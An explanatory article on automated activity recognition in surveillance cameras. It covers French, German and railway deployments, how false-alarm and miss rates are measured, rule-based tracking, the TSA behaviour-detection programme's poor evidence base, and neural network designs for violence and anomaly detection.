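# Activity recognition in surveillance video: how behaviour is classified and how often the labels are wrong

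## What behaviour-detecting cameras do and how their errors are named

Activity recognition is the automatic labelling of what people in a video are doing. In surveillance, software labels live footage, often from ordinary security cameras that were already in place, with terms such as "intrusion", "fight", "fall" or simply "unusual". When a label is one the owner wants to know about, the software sends a message, called an alarm, to the operator who watches the screens and checks incoming alarms. An event is the real occurrence that should trigger an alarm, such as a person walking onto a railway line. The software can raise an alarm when there is no event, or fail to raise one when there is.

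Police forces and railways have been the most visible users. Berlin police began continuous automated monitoring of Kottbusser Tor, a square in Kreuzberg, in late October 2026, as Schwarzbeck reported in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026) for the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org. About 30 cameras feed the software, and test runs had started on 6 October, according to Schwarzbeck's *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (2026). Police in Hamburg use software developed with the Fraunhofer Institute to detect violence on two squares. It detected one dangerous assault in time for officers to step in, according to *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, though the OECD marks that summary as AI-generated. In June 2026 the same log recorded a plan in North Rhine-Westphalia to protect train conductors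 with live video analysis (*AI-Enhanced Video Surveillance Proposed to Protect Train Staff in NRW*, 2026).

Software that detects behaviour appeals to rail operators because they have far more cameras than their staff can watch. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the evaluation of France's 2024 trial of such software at large public events, reports that SNCF, the French national railway, has about 11,000 cameras in the stations of the Paris region, and that RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has over 14,000 on its network. Counting the cameras on trains, SNCF has some 70,000, for a few dozen video operators. If there were fifty operators, all working at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch. British control rooms often cover hundreds of miles of track on scores of screens, and some trespassers go unnoticed, according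 to RAIL's *How AI is improving safety on the UK network*.

Events are also rare for any one camera. Sydney Trains counted 2,370 trespass incidents in one year, some years ago, four of them fatal (iTnews' *Sydney Trains runs AI over CCTV footage to detect trespassers*). That is about 6.5 a day across a whole city's railway, so an operator watching one platform will rarely see one.

### From the track to the operator's screen

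Suppose a person steps off a platform onto the tracks. A fixed camera films it and sends the video to a server. At SNCF, the video travels over a dedicated fibre network to a data centre. The server stores the footage and hosts the video management software, which operators use to view any camera. The detection software also runs on a server, although some manufacturers build it into the camera.

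Some days earlier, a technician drew a polygon around the track bed in this camera's picture and switched on the "intrusion" label for that area. This is part of camera calibration, the setting of detection zones, thresholds and delays for each camera individually. The software now outlines each person in the picture and raises an alarm when an outline falls inside the polygon.

At SNCF, an alarm contained only the camera, date, time and type of event, and the system immediately deleted the analysed pictures and their outlines. Operators opened the camera in their usual video program and had to work out the reason for the alarm themselves, because neither of the two products in the French trial marked the location of the detected event on the operator's picture. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP would have liked a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the scene without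 a hint from the software.

Operators can also open neighbouring cameras, including those without detection software, to get a second angle. If someone is on the track, the operator calls for help. This happened at the Gare du Nord in Paris, where an alarm led an operator to a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area. The operator alerted the station's security staff, and the national police caught the person further on. RATP added a step in which operators in a separate room first checked each alarm and passed only the plausible ones to the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone.

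### A label for conduct, not a name

Activity recognition labels what a person is doing, and it should give the same label to anyone who does the same thing. It does not tell the operator who the person is, unlike face recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored ones. When the city of Mannheim started its system, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, a German detectives' association, said the software was meant to detect hitting, kicking and falling and should not be confused with face recognition (*Intelligente Videoüberwachung an Kriminalitätsbrennpunkten in Mannheim gestartet* (2018)).

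French law banned face recognition and any other use of biometric data in the 2024 trial, so the software could flag an unattended suitcase but could not search for its owner. It also could not tell one passer-by from another, so if the owner walked off and a stranger stopped beside the suitcase, the software could treat the suitcase as attended.

Terms in this area are used inconsistently, so a buyer should ask what a supplier means by them. The European Commission has described behaviour analysis as a way to "identify persons who may pose a threat to security" (quoted in IamExpat's *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour analysis*). Here "identify" seems to mean "pick out" rather than "name". The Comité d'évaluation wrote that the French software did no behavioural analysis, although the software flagged people who walked the wrong way, which is a form of activity recognition.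 The committee probably used "behavioural analysis" to mean guessing people's intentions or emotions.

A person flagged by an anonymous alarm can still be identified. An operator can follow the person manually from camera to camera, and a police officer on the scene can ask for identity papers. Police can also use behaviour analysis and real-time remote identification on the same street. According to IamExpat's undated article, Hamburg adopted real-time remote identification in 2025, but no German state had yet used the two together.

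### Three questions for the software

Detecting the person on the tracks is an example of the simplest task for such a system, which is to check whether somebody has broken a fixed rule. A human writes the rule in advance, for example that nobody may be inside a given polygon, that traffic must go from left to right, or that no more than a set number of people may stand on each square metre. The software needs a trained neural network to find the people in the picture, but it then applies the rule by geometry and counting, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it.

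Detecting a fight or a fall requires recognising a particular action, which a polygon can't do, so the software has to learn the action from examples. The supplier shows it many short videos, each labelled with the correct answer ("this is a fall", "this is not"), until it can label new ones. What it has learned is harder to inspect than a rule, and its mistakes can look odd to a human. For instance, AlgorithmWatch reported in *AI-powered surveillance* that the Mannheim system can confuse hugging with strangling.

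A buyer who doesn't know what to look for may also use anomaly detection. The software learns what is normal from footage of ordinary days and flags whatever departs from it. Nobody has to list the behaviours beforehand, which is useful when the dangerous ones are rare or hard to foresee. But unusual behaviour is not the same as dangerous behaviour, so the software may flag a brass band on the platform and miss a pickpocket who looks normal at rush hour.

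Vision-language models, a newer kind of software, take images and text as input and produce text, so an operator can ask any of these questions in ordinary words.

### Frames, scores and thresholds

A video is a series of still images, or frames, often around 25 a second. A clip is a short run of consecutive frames, perhaps a few seconds long. One frame is enough to show that a person is inside a polygon, but often not enough to identify an action, since a raised arm could be part of a punch or a wave.

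For each frame or clip, the software computes a score that rises as the footage matches the label more closely. Scores often run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.8 does not generally mean an 80% chance that the event is real. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms.

Fixed rules also have thresholds, but in more familiar units. In the French trial, operators often set the crowd-density threshold so high that the software raised an alarm only when, for example, more than ten people were packed at over five per square metre. The Comité d'évaluation says this is why the software made no density detections at the 2024 Cannes film festival. A lack of alarms may therefore be due to the settings as much as to the crowd.

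### Four outcomes

Each clip either contains an event or does not, and the system either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows counts from an invented test in which someone collected 100 clips from the platform camera, watched them all, and found that 10 show a person on the tracks.

| | Person on the tracks (10 clips) | Nobody on the tracks (90 clips) |
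|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm: 8 | False alarm: 9 |
| No alarm | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 81 |

Engineers call a correct alarm a true positive, a false alarm a false positive, a miss a false negative and a correct silence a true negative. A typical false alarm on a railway occurs when a person stands safely on the platform but their head and chest overlap the track in the flat picture, so the software places them on it. A miss can happen when a dense crowd hides somebody inside the monitored zone.

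Operators discover false alarms when they open the camera and find nothing, but they get no alert when the software misses an event. Counting misses requires people to watch the footage independently and compare what they saw with the software's alerts. This is expensive, and the Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators had rarely done it.

A relevant alarm is a correct alarm that the operator considers worth acting on. If a maintenance worker who is authorised to be on the track sets off the intrusion alarm, the alarm is correct, because a person is in the zone, but it is not relevant. A system can therefore produce many correct alarms and hardly any relevant ones. One event may also produce several alarms. RATP set a minimum gap of 30 seconds between alarms of the same type from the same camera and zone, so a worker who stayed in view for five minutes could set off about ten.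 Anyone comparing two systems should check whether the figures count events, clips or alarms.

### Recall, precision, false positive rate and ROC-AUC

Recall is the share of events that raise an alarm. In the invented test it is 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.

Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to an event, here 8 / (8 + 9) = 47%. In more than half of this system's alarms, nobody is on the tracks. Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs in the footage. On a real platform, far fewer than one clip in ten shows a trespasser, so precision would be much lower.

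The false positive rate is the share of event-free clips that the system wrongly flags: 9 / (9 + 81) = 10%.

If a system raises 17 alarms and nine of them are false, and 90 clips contain no event, the false alarms are 10% of the event-free clips and 53% of the alarms. People call both figures "the false positive rate", or something close to it. When SNCF reported 62% false positives for abandoned objects during the Olympics, it had divided 168 false alarms by 270 alarms, which gives one minus precision. The strict false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of event-free clips. A supplier's figure is hard to interpret unless the supplier says what it divided by.

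Overall accuracy, the share of clips that the system labels correctly, is an even worse guide. The system scores 89% in the invented test, but software that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

These figures hold for one threshold. If the operator lowers it, the system might catch 9 of the 10 trespassers but also flag 18 of the 90 quiet clips. Recall would then rise to 90%, the false positive rate would double to 20%, and precision would fall to 9 / 27 = 33%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed trespasser is compared with nine more wasted checks, which cannot be calculated from a formula for the software's quality.

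Researchers often use ROC-AUC to compare detectors without picking a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event clip scores higher than a randomly chosen event-free one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 10 event clips and 90 event-free clips form 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. If the event clip has the higher score in 810 of them, ROC-AUC is 810 / 900 = 0.90.

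That figure describes how well the software sorts the clips from most to least suspicious over every possible threshold, but an operator works at only one. The 0.90 is the same for the setting with 17 alarms and the setting with 27, and it doesn't show that most of the alarms are false in both.

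## Defining a behaviour and detecting it with tracking and fixed rules

Every count of misses and false alarms depends on how the event is defined. Even "a person on the tracks" needs a definition, because a passenger may sit on the platform edge with both legs over the rails. The Comité d'évaluation regards that passenger as in danger, although the camera shows the body partly on the platform and partly on the track. An alarm for this passenger is correct if the buyer's definition includes people sitting on the edge, and false if it doesn't. If the software raises no alarm, that counts as a miss only under the first definition.

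### From what a camera films to what someone intends

Some labels name observable behaviour. The city of Nice called two of its algorithms "line crossing" and "intrusion zone", according to a decision of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Two people who watch the same clip and know where the line runs will nearly always agree on whether somebody crossed it.

Whether a bag has been abandoned or two people are fighting is a matter of interpretation. The camera films a bag with nobody next to it, or two people gripping each other. The viewer has to infer that the owner is not coming back or that the grip is hostile, and sensible viewers will sometimes disagree.

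Labels such as "suspicious" and "about to steal" are inferences. They refer to someone's thoughts or to a future event, and the footage can show only signs of either.

A buyer can estimate where a label falls on this range before any software arrives by having two people independently label the same 100 clips using the written definition. If they agree on 85, software that matched one of them perfectly would score only 85% against the other, so a supplier claiming 97% accuracy for that label would need to explain the figure.

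Rewording a label can make it describe something more observable, but the new label can also include people the original was not meant to cover. "About to steal" can become "puts an item from the shelf into their own bag", which a camera can film, but some of those customers will pay at the till. "Loitering" can become "stays inside this polygon for more than five minutes", which also covers someone waiting for a friend.

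### The eight events France allowed

The French decree of 28 August 2023 limited the software to eight events. The people who set up the cameras still had something to decide about each one.

| Event in the decree | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Abandoned object | How long alone, how far from anyone, which objects |
| Weapon present or in use | Whether a police officer's pistol counts |
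| Person or vehicle going against the common direction | How far they must go |
| Person or vehicle entering, or present in, a forbidden or sensitive zone | Where the boundary runs, and at what hours |
| Person on the ground after a fall | How to exclude people who lay down on purpose |
| Crowd movement | How many people, and how fast |
| Too many people in one place | How many per square metre, over what area |
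| Outbreak of fire | How small a flame counts |

The list does not include fighting or anything like "suspicious behaviour". The law limited it to events that could present or reveal a risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people, and the choice drew on a national risk analysis to which 25 public and private bodies contributed. A camera can film someone dumping rubbish quite well, but CNIL (2024), the French data protection regulator, gives fly-tipping as an example of something towns may not detect by algorithm on their street cameras without a law that permits it. A new law extends the Olympic trial rules to 2030 and widens the places they cover, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that opposes the technology.

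The state's tender was more cautious than the decree. Bidders had to offer detection of zone intrusion, crowd movement and crowd density, while detection of abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional. Wintics, which supplied the software in Paris, chose not to develop weapon detection because it did not think its product was good enough at it.

Even events that can be observed almost directly needed numerical thresholds that the decree does not set. On a visit to an Olympic site, members of the committee saw that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger a wrong-way alarm. Crowd movement was harder, as SNCF found it difficult to define a rapid gathering or dispersal, and the software sometimes flagged groups who were walking the same way without hurrying.

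### An abandoned bag

To detect abandoned luggage with a fixed rule, someone has to choose how long a bag can be left before the system raises an alarm. The Comité d'évaluation uses one minute as its example. With that limit, a traveller who leaves a suitcase on a station concourse and queues for two minutes at a ticket machine will set off an alarm. A five-minute limit would avoid this, but the operator would not be alerted to a dangerous bag until it had been there for five minutes.

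The distance matters as much. If "attended" means that somebody is within one metre, a suitcase counts as abandoned when its owner is standing two metres away. If the limit is five metres, hardly any bag in a busy station counts as abandoned, because a passer-by is usually that close.

The software can also raise an alarm when the owner is standing right next to the suitcase but just outside the picture. The committee considers such a bag not really abandoned, but says one can also argue that the detection worked, since an operator can check the scene and the alarm does no harm. The software sometimes failed to find owners inside the picture who were sitting down, who wore clothes close in colour to the floor or the wall, or whose legs were behind their luggage.

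Strangers cause the opposite error, since the software can take any of them for the owner. If passers-by come within the chosen distance at random moments, on average λ times a minute, and each one resets a timer that has to reach T minutes, the average wait for an alarm is (e^(λT) − 1) / λ minutes. With a one-minute timer, the average wait is 1.7 minutes with one passer-by a minute, 6.4 minutes with three, and 67 minutes with six. Cutting the timer to 30 seconds brings the last figure down to about 3 minutes, but the software will then also flag luggage whose owner steps away for half a minute. Real passers-by tend to come in bunches, which leaves longer gaps, so real waits are probably shorter. Still, the formula fits the committee's finding that the software mostly detected personal luggage correctly when the area around it was completely empty, which is rare in a station.

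Someone also has to decide which objects count. SNCF sorted objects by whether staff could see what was inside. It treated buckets, brooms and posts as irrelevant, and suitcases, opaque bin bags and gas cylinders as possibly worth a check.

After these choices, the event might be defined as a bag, suitcase, opaque bin bag or gas cylinder that stays still inside the concourse polygon for 60 seconds with no person within two metres. This definition replaces a judgement about whether an owner has abandoned the object with conditions that can be observed, and the mismatch between the two will produce unwanted alarms.

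### When the software is wrong and when the rule is

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical from operational false alarms. In a technical false alarm, the software misreads the picture, for instance by flagging a puddle as a bag. An operational false alarm is a correct alarm that is not relevant, such as one for an authorised worker on the tracks. During the Olympics, 81 of SNCF's 102 correct abandoned-object alarms were for cleaning and maintenance equipment.

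A supplier can reasonably leave operational false alarms out of the false-alarm count, but the operator who had to check the camera will probably include them. Their error rates for the same week can therefore be very different, so a contract that promises "under 10% false alarms" has to specify whether operational false alarms count.

Technical and operational false alarms also have different remedies. Technical ones call for more varied training examples or a better camera position. In the French trial, the software could not be retrained on the footage it analysed, because the law did not allow anyone to collect that footage for training. For operational false alarms, a technician can redraw the zone, lengthen the minimum gap between alarms, or switch a rule off during hours when no patrol is available to respond. Operators in the trial also wanted a button to pause one camera while maintenance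 staff were at work, but the products had none. All of these fixes can cause misses. For example, a rule that is off at night will not detect a trespasser then, and a second event may not raise an alarm if it happens too soon after the first.

Whether some alarms are false depends on how the event is defined. At the Christmas market in Cannes, the weapon detector flagged a toy gun won at a fairground stall. This was a technical false alarm if the event is "weapon", but a correct alarm if the event is "object that looks like a gun", and many police officers would want it. The committee cites the detection as evidence that the software had improved since the film festival in May, when it missed some of the real weapons that police were carrying.

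### Detect, track, apply the rule

Rule-based software of this sort usually works in three stages.

The first stage is detection. A neural network trained on many labelled pictures takes one frame and returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class such as "person" or "suitcase", and a score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Detection treats every frame separately, so the output doesn't include where anyone was a moment earlier.

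The second stage is tracking, which links the boxes over time. A simple tracker compares each box in the new frame with those in the last one and gives the same identity number to the pair that overlaps most. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If a person 50 cm wide walks across the picture at 1.4 metres a second, they move 5.6 cm between frames at 25 frames a second, and the overlap is 0.80, which makes the match easy. At five frames a second the overlap falls to 0.28. At one frame a second the boxes do not touch, so the tracker cannot use overlap to match them.

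The Comité d'évaluation reports that cameras on a 4G connection sometimes could not send enough frames for the detection to work properly. In Cannes, when the video skipped while a vehicle was moving slowly or turning round, the software could not determine whether the vehicle was going the wrong way.

A track number lasts only while the tracker can follow the box, so it doesn't reliably identify a person. Someone who walks behind a pillar may come out with a new number, and two people who cross paths may swap numbers. Any timer attached to the number then restarts, or keeps running for the wrong person.

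In the third stage the software applies the rule, which takes only school geometry:

- Zone: draw a straight line from the person's position out to the edge of the picture and count how often it crosses the sides of the polygon. An odd count means the person is inside.
- Line: for a line from A to B and a person at (x, y), compute (xB − xA)(y − yA) − (yB − yA)(x − xA). The result is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, so a change of sign between frames is a crossing, and the direction of the change gives the direction of travel.
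- Timer: record when a condition became true, and compare with the clock.
- Density: count the people in a polygon and divide by its floor area in square metres.

Density depends heavily on the count. The software sometimes undercounted tightly packed groups, particularly in footage from the high cameras the Paris police used. It also did worse when a camera was too close to show whole bodies.

Here is the suitcase rule as pseudocode. The two limits are invented.

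```
MIN_DISTANCE = 2 metres
TIME_LIMIT   = 60 seconds

for every new frame:
    for each tracked bag:
        if the bag is moving or is outside the zone:
            bag.alone_since = none
        else if any person is within MIN_DISTANCE of the bag:
            bag.alone_since = none
        else if bag.alone_since is none:
            bag.alone_since = now
        else if now - bag.alone_since >= TIME_LIMIT
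                and bag.alarm_sent is false:
            send alarm "abandoned object"
            bag.alarm_sent = true
```

A buyer might ask for a timer that pauses when a stranger walks past, instead of resetting. Or the software could store the track number of whoever put the bag down and ignore everyone else, so that passers-by don't affect the timer for as long as the tracker keeps following that person.

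The rule does not correct errors from earlier stages. If the network fails to find a seated owner, the condition "any person is within MIN_DISTANCE" is false and the timer starts. French operators also got alarms for benches, signs and bins, and sometimes for people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people. In those cases the geometry was correct, but the box had the wrong class.

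Fixed zones also require the camera's view to stay the same. If somebody knocks a camera, the polygon covers the wrong piece of floor, and the software produces both false alarms and misses until a technician recalibrates it. SNCF left cameras with optical zoom out of the trial for a related reason. When an operator turns such a camera, the zone either goes out of view or moves with the picture and covers the wrong area.

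### Why a passenger on the platform appears on the tracks

The platform-edge error comes from projecting a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image. Suppose a camera hangs 4 metres above a platform and looks across it towards the tracks. A passenger 1.7 metres tall stands 5 metres from the camera, measured along the floor, and the platform edge is 1 metre beyond them.

Suppose a camera is mounted 4 metres above a platform, and a passenger 1.7 metres tall stands 5 metres away from it along the ground, 1 metre from the platform edge. In the image, the passenger's feet appear on the platform but the head appears over the track. A straight line from the camera past a point on the body at height z reaches platform level at a distance of d × H / (H − z), where H is the camera's height and d is the passenger's distance from the camera. For the top of the head this gives 5 × 4 / 2.3 = 8.7 metres,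 which is 2.7 metres past the edge. Every part of the body above about 67 cm, from the thighs up, appears over the track. Software that raises an alarm whenever any part of a person's outline falls inside the polygon marking the track will raise a false alarm for this passenger.

One remedy is to test only the lowest point of the box, where the feet should be. This works for a passenger standing in the open. In a crowd, other people hide the feet, and the lowest visible point may be the waist, a metre above the platform. The formula puts that point 67 cm past the edge, so the false alarm recurs. The feet rule can also miss a person sitting on the edge with their back to the camera, because the platform hides their legs and the box ends at the hips, on the safe side of the edge.

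Another remedy is to raise the camera. At 8 metres, only the part of the passenger above 1.33 metres overlaps the track. But people look smaller from a higher camera, and the Comité d'évaluation found that detection got worse with distance. A technician can also move the polygon back from the edge, but someone lying on the near side of the track may then be outside it. The committee advised drawing the zones more tightly around really dangerous intrusions and refining them over successive trials.

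Trains make this harder because a person in an open carriage door occupies the same part of the picture as a person on the track. SNCF's software at first reported people getting on and off trains as intruders because it had trouble detecting where the train began and ended. The rule was correct for an empty track, but it did not include the condition that no train was standing there.

### Officers who looked for bad intentions

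"Suspicious" behaviour cannot be defined by drawing a polygon on the camera image. The largest body of evidence on detecting it comes from human observers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checks, trained officers to pick out passengers whose behaviour suggested stress, fear or deception. By 2012 about 3,000 of these officers worked at 176 airports, and the programme had cost roughly $900 million since 2007.

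The officers' method was itself a set of fixed rules. They learned 94 signs, gave points for each one they saw, and sent a passenger for a search and a conversation once the points passed a threshold. They brought in the police if the points passed a higher threshold. According to TSA, an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little to support this. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection, in which people judging by behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said different officers could read certain signs differently. Referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per officer for every 160 hours of work. At 49 airports over two years, officers made about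 61,000 referrals, of which 8,700 went on to the police and 365 (0.6% of all referrals) ended in arrest. The recorded reasons for arrest included false documents, drugs, undeclared cash and outstanding warrants, but not terrorism. TSA said it rarely learned how other agencies' investigations had ended.

A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent body, reported that the programme's officers were between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO thought the comparison unsound, for reasons that can also apply to software trials. The officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers chosen for their behaviour also started with enough points to be well on the way to a police referral, while the random ones started at or near zero and faced the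 same threshold. Since an arrest required contact with the police, this biased the arrest figures in the programme's favour. The department disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its advice to limit the programme's funding.

TSA then cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and submitted 178 sources to support them. The signs included how a passenger swallows and how wide their eyes are. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 175 of the sources offered no valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Of the 178 sources, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. In the same year, TSA ended the stand-alone programme and moved its officers into ordinary screening.

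These findings don't show that software must fail. The 54% figure is for human judges, and software can examine every frame of a video without getting tired. In 2013, GAO described automated methods that combine body movement, voice and very brief facial expressions as promising but at an early stage. Neither report tested a camera system. The spread between 0 and 26 referrals also comes partly from human judgement, whereas software with a fixed threshold gives the same clip the same result every time.

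One review that GAO cites found only weak links between deception and most of the signs researchers had studied, including fidgeting, shifts of posture and lack of eye contact. Another noted that people tend to move less when they lie, contrary to general belief. If fidgeting is only weakly related to intent, measuring it precisely helps very little. A combination of weak signs might work better than any one of them, but a supplier would have to demonstrate this on people whose intentions were independently known.

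Such people are hard to find, and this seems to me the main obstacle for software too.

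## Training a neural network to recognise named actions

People who watch a clip of a fight or a fall will mostly agree on what it shows, even though video cannot record what anyone intended. A supplier can therefore label such clips and train a neural network on them.

### From a block of frames to a probability

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a system built in Bucharest whose action module labels each two-second stretch of video "normal", "fight" or "vandalism". The module takes 32 frames from the stretch, each 224 by 224 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives about 4.8 million numbers. From these it computes three raw scores, one per label.

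A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the raw scores are 1 for "normal", 3 for "fight" and 0 for "vandalism", the powers are 2.7, 20.1 and 1.0, and the probabilities are 11.4%, 84.4% and 4.2%. This system raises an alarm when "fight" or "vandalism" passes 50%. Because the probabilities of the three labels must add up to 100%, the network cannot output "none of these", and it has to classify someone having a seizure under one of the three.

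The network computes its output from the input using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label. A common loss function is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the clip shows a fight and 3.2 if it shows vandalism. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

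Clips of real fights are scarce, so developers usually start from a network already trained on general video. Dumitru and Spînu started from one trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of web videos showing 400 everyday actions. They replaced its last layer with a three-output layer and trained only that layer for five passes through the data, then trained the whole network at a lower learning rate. They used 2,097 training clips.

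### Four designs

Since one frame is often not enough to identify an action, a network has to combine several. The four main designs do this differently.

Two-stream systems, which date from 2014, combine two networks. One receives a colour frame and responds to appearance, such as a bat or a person on the floor. The other receives optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moved between neighbouring frames. The system averages their scores. Supplying movement directly helps when there are few training clips, but computing the flow is slow. Dropping frames saves less time than developers expect. *Real-Time Human Action Recognition on Embedded Platforms* (2024) reports that each flow computation took longer when the frame rate fell from 30 to 6 a second, because people move further between frames.

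Three-dimensional convolution largely replaced optical flow. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image, and one grid might respond to vertical edges. A three-dimensional grid also extends over time, for example 3 by 3 pixels by 3 frames, so it can respond to an edge that is moving left. C3D (2015) worked on 16 frames at a time, and I3D (2017) and SlowFast (2019) followed. SlowFast, which Dumitru and Spînu use, keeps the two streams without the optical flow. One path takes 8 frames and mostly captures what is in the scene, and the other takes 32 and captures movement.

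A 3 × 3 × 3 grid needs more computation than a flat one because it has 27 weights instead of nine, but this matters less than it used to. On a laptop graphics card, one pass through Dumitru and Spînu's network took 8 milliseconds, and the system needs one pass for every 30 frames. A card that did nothing else could in principle serve about 125 cameras at 30 frames a second. The short clip is a harder limit to overcome, because a network that receives two seconds of video cannot connect a person who puts down a bag with the same person leaving a minute later.

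Skeleton networks classify actions from the positions of people's joints instead of the full image. A pose estimator finds each person's joints, often 17 points from nose to ankles. A graph network then links the joints along the bones and links each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer updates its representation of each joint using the joints linked to it. For one person over 32 frames, the input is about 1,100 coordinates instead of 4.8 million colour values. The graph version dates from 2018 and is still in use. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) describes a public-safety system that runs a pose estimator, a motion model and a graph network in sequence, and names the Mannheim project as similar work.

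Reducing people to joint positions removes clothing, skin colour and background from the input, along with knives, bags and faces. A hug and a stranglehold can put the joints in nearly the same places, which may be part of the reason the Mannheim software can confuse them. If the pose estimator puts an arm in the wrong place, no later step can correct it.

Video transformers, in use since about 2021, cut a clip into small blocks, for example 16 by 16 pixels by 2 frames, and compare every block with every other. This lets a single layer link a movement at the start of the clip with one at the end. A 32-frame clip gives 3,136 such blocks and about 9.8 million comparisons per layer, and doubling the clip's length quadruples the comparisons. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) gives this amount of computation as the reason to try state-space models for violence detection. In these newer models, computation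 grows only in proportion to the clip's length.

Researchers often compare designs on RWF-2000, a set of 2,000 surveillance clips, some violent and some not. In *Vi-SAFE* (2025), TSN, a network that samples frames from across each clip, labelled 77.0% of clips correctly, compared with 82.8% for C3D and 87.8% for a skeleton network. The paper's own system, which combines an object detector with TSN, reached 88.0%, but its lead over the skeleton network is smaller than the variation between its runs. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) reports the best recent figure, 95.25%, and attributes it more to training on clips of one or two seconds than to any special architecture.

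### Learning from whole videos

Training on short clips requires somebody to find the seconds in which the action happens. Labelling a four-minute recording "contains a robbery" is far quicker than marking the first and last frames of the robbery. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, showed how to train using only labels for whole recordings.

They divide every video into 32 segments of equal length. A network gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, and training takes one crime video and one normal video at a time. Nobody knows which segment of the crime video shows the crime, but at least one does, and none in the normal video does. The highest score in the crime video should therefore beat the highest score in the normal one. If a₁ to a₃₂ are the crime video's scores and n₁ to n₃₂ the normal video's, the loss is:

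```
loss = max(0, 1 − max(a₁ … a₃₂) + max(n₁ … n₃₂))
       + λ₁ × sum of (aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)²
       + λ₂ × sum of aᵢ
```

Suppose each video has four segments instead of 32. The crime video scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and the normal one scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first line gives 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8. The training program lowers this by raising the 0.7 and reducing the 0.5. When the highest scores in the two videos are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.2.

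The second line penalises jumps in score between neighbouring segments, because an event does not stop and start from one segment to the next. The third penalises high scores throughout the crime video, because a crime usually takes up only a small part of it. Sultani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00008, so in the example these lines add only 0.00015 to the loss, but including them raised ROC-AUC on the test videos from 74.44% to 75.41%.

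The method works because ordinary things appear in both kinds of video. If the network gives a high score to a passing bus in a crime video, it will eventually do the same in a normal video, and training will lower that score. But anything common in the crime videos and rare in the normal ones can keep a high score, even if it has nothing to do with crime.

Another weakness is that the network learns what a crime looks like only from the highest-scoring segment of the crime video. D'Amicantonio, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Guided by Gaussian Splatters Matters*, argue that it therefore learns explosions well but confuses shoplifting with normal behaviour. Many later methods average the k highest scores, but Li and Xiao (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, argue that no fixed k suits both a two-second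 punch and a long burglary. They instead weight each segment by its similarity to a summary of the whole video. D'Amicantonio and colleagues find every peak in the scores, give the segments around it target values that fall off in a bell curve, and train a separate small network for each type of crime.

### UCF-Crime and the best scores on it

Sultani and colleagues also published UCF-Crime, the video collection on which most researchers in this area now report results. It has 1,900 videos totalling 128 hours. Half of the videos are normal, and the other half cover 13 classes: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. Ten annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages and discarded pranks, news footage, hand-held recordings and videos in which the event was unclear. For the 290 test videos,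 several people marked when each event began and ended.

The average video has 7,247 frames, or about four minutes at 30 frames a second, so each of its 32 segments lasts about 7.5 seconds. The network receives the average of the features from the whole segment, so a single punch can have little effect on its input.

The usual test on UCF-Crime measures only whether software scores frames from the marked events higher than other frames, so a high score does not mean that the software can name the crime. When Sultani and colleagues tested how well two networks of the time could sort videos into the 13 classes, C3D was right in 23.0% of cases and the other network in 28.4%, against about 8% for guessing.

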